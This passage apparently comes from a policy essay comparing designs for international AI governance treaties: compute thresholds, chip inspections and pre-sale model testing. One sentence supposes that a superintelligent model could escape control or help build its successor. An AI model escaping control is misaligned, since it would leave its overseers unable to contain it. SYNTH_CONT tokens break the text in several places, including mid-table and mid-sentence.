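Regulators and the UN's scientific panel on AI could do some of the technical work. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that they jointly develop a common evaluation framework for frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Compliance with the framework would not be a condition of sale, but a treaty could make it one.

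This treaty could also set an easier threshold. If it required 20 per cent of world GDP and dropped the population test, the September signatories and the rest of the EU would already meet the threshold.

Amadori rejects this approach, arguing that the world has to restrict the development of powerful AI, not only its deployment. The objection is sound for superintelligence, because a model could escape or help to build its successor before anyone tried to sell it. Leicht, by contrast, objects that even a rule about sales becomes a rule about development if the market is important enough, and that developers will ask Washington for help once the rule becomes a real burden. This risk limits how strict the test can be, but it is much smaller than the risk an embargo would create.

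| Design | Main rule | What it needs from the United States and China | What it could do if both refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-power treaty | No superintelligence, with rising penalties for outsiders | Nothing at first, but both must eventually give in | Perhaps slow them, at great cost to members |
| MIRI's draft | Limits on training and research, with inspected chips | Joint leadership from the start | Almost nothing |
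| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips only for countries with certified rules | American cooperation, and later China's | Some control over chips that members export |
| Common test | An independent test before sale | Nothing from governments, but developers must give access | Test most models sold in members' markets |

A single treaty could combine the first two goals with the last by setting a different threshold for each chapter. The testing chapter could take effect once its members had 20 per cent of world GDP. A second chapter, with limits on training and inspections of chips, could wait until its members had 80 per cent of the world's AI compute. Since about 72 per cent is in the United States, the second chapter would not take effect until the United States joined, along with either China or countries with nearly half of the remaining compute. Meanwhile, members would train the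 inspectors and agree on the measurements that the second chapter would need.
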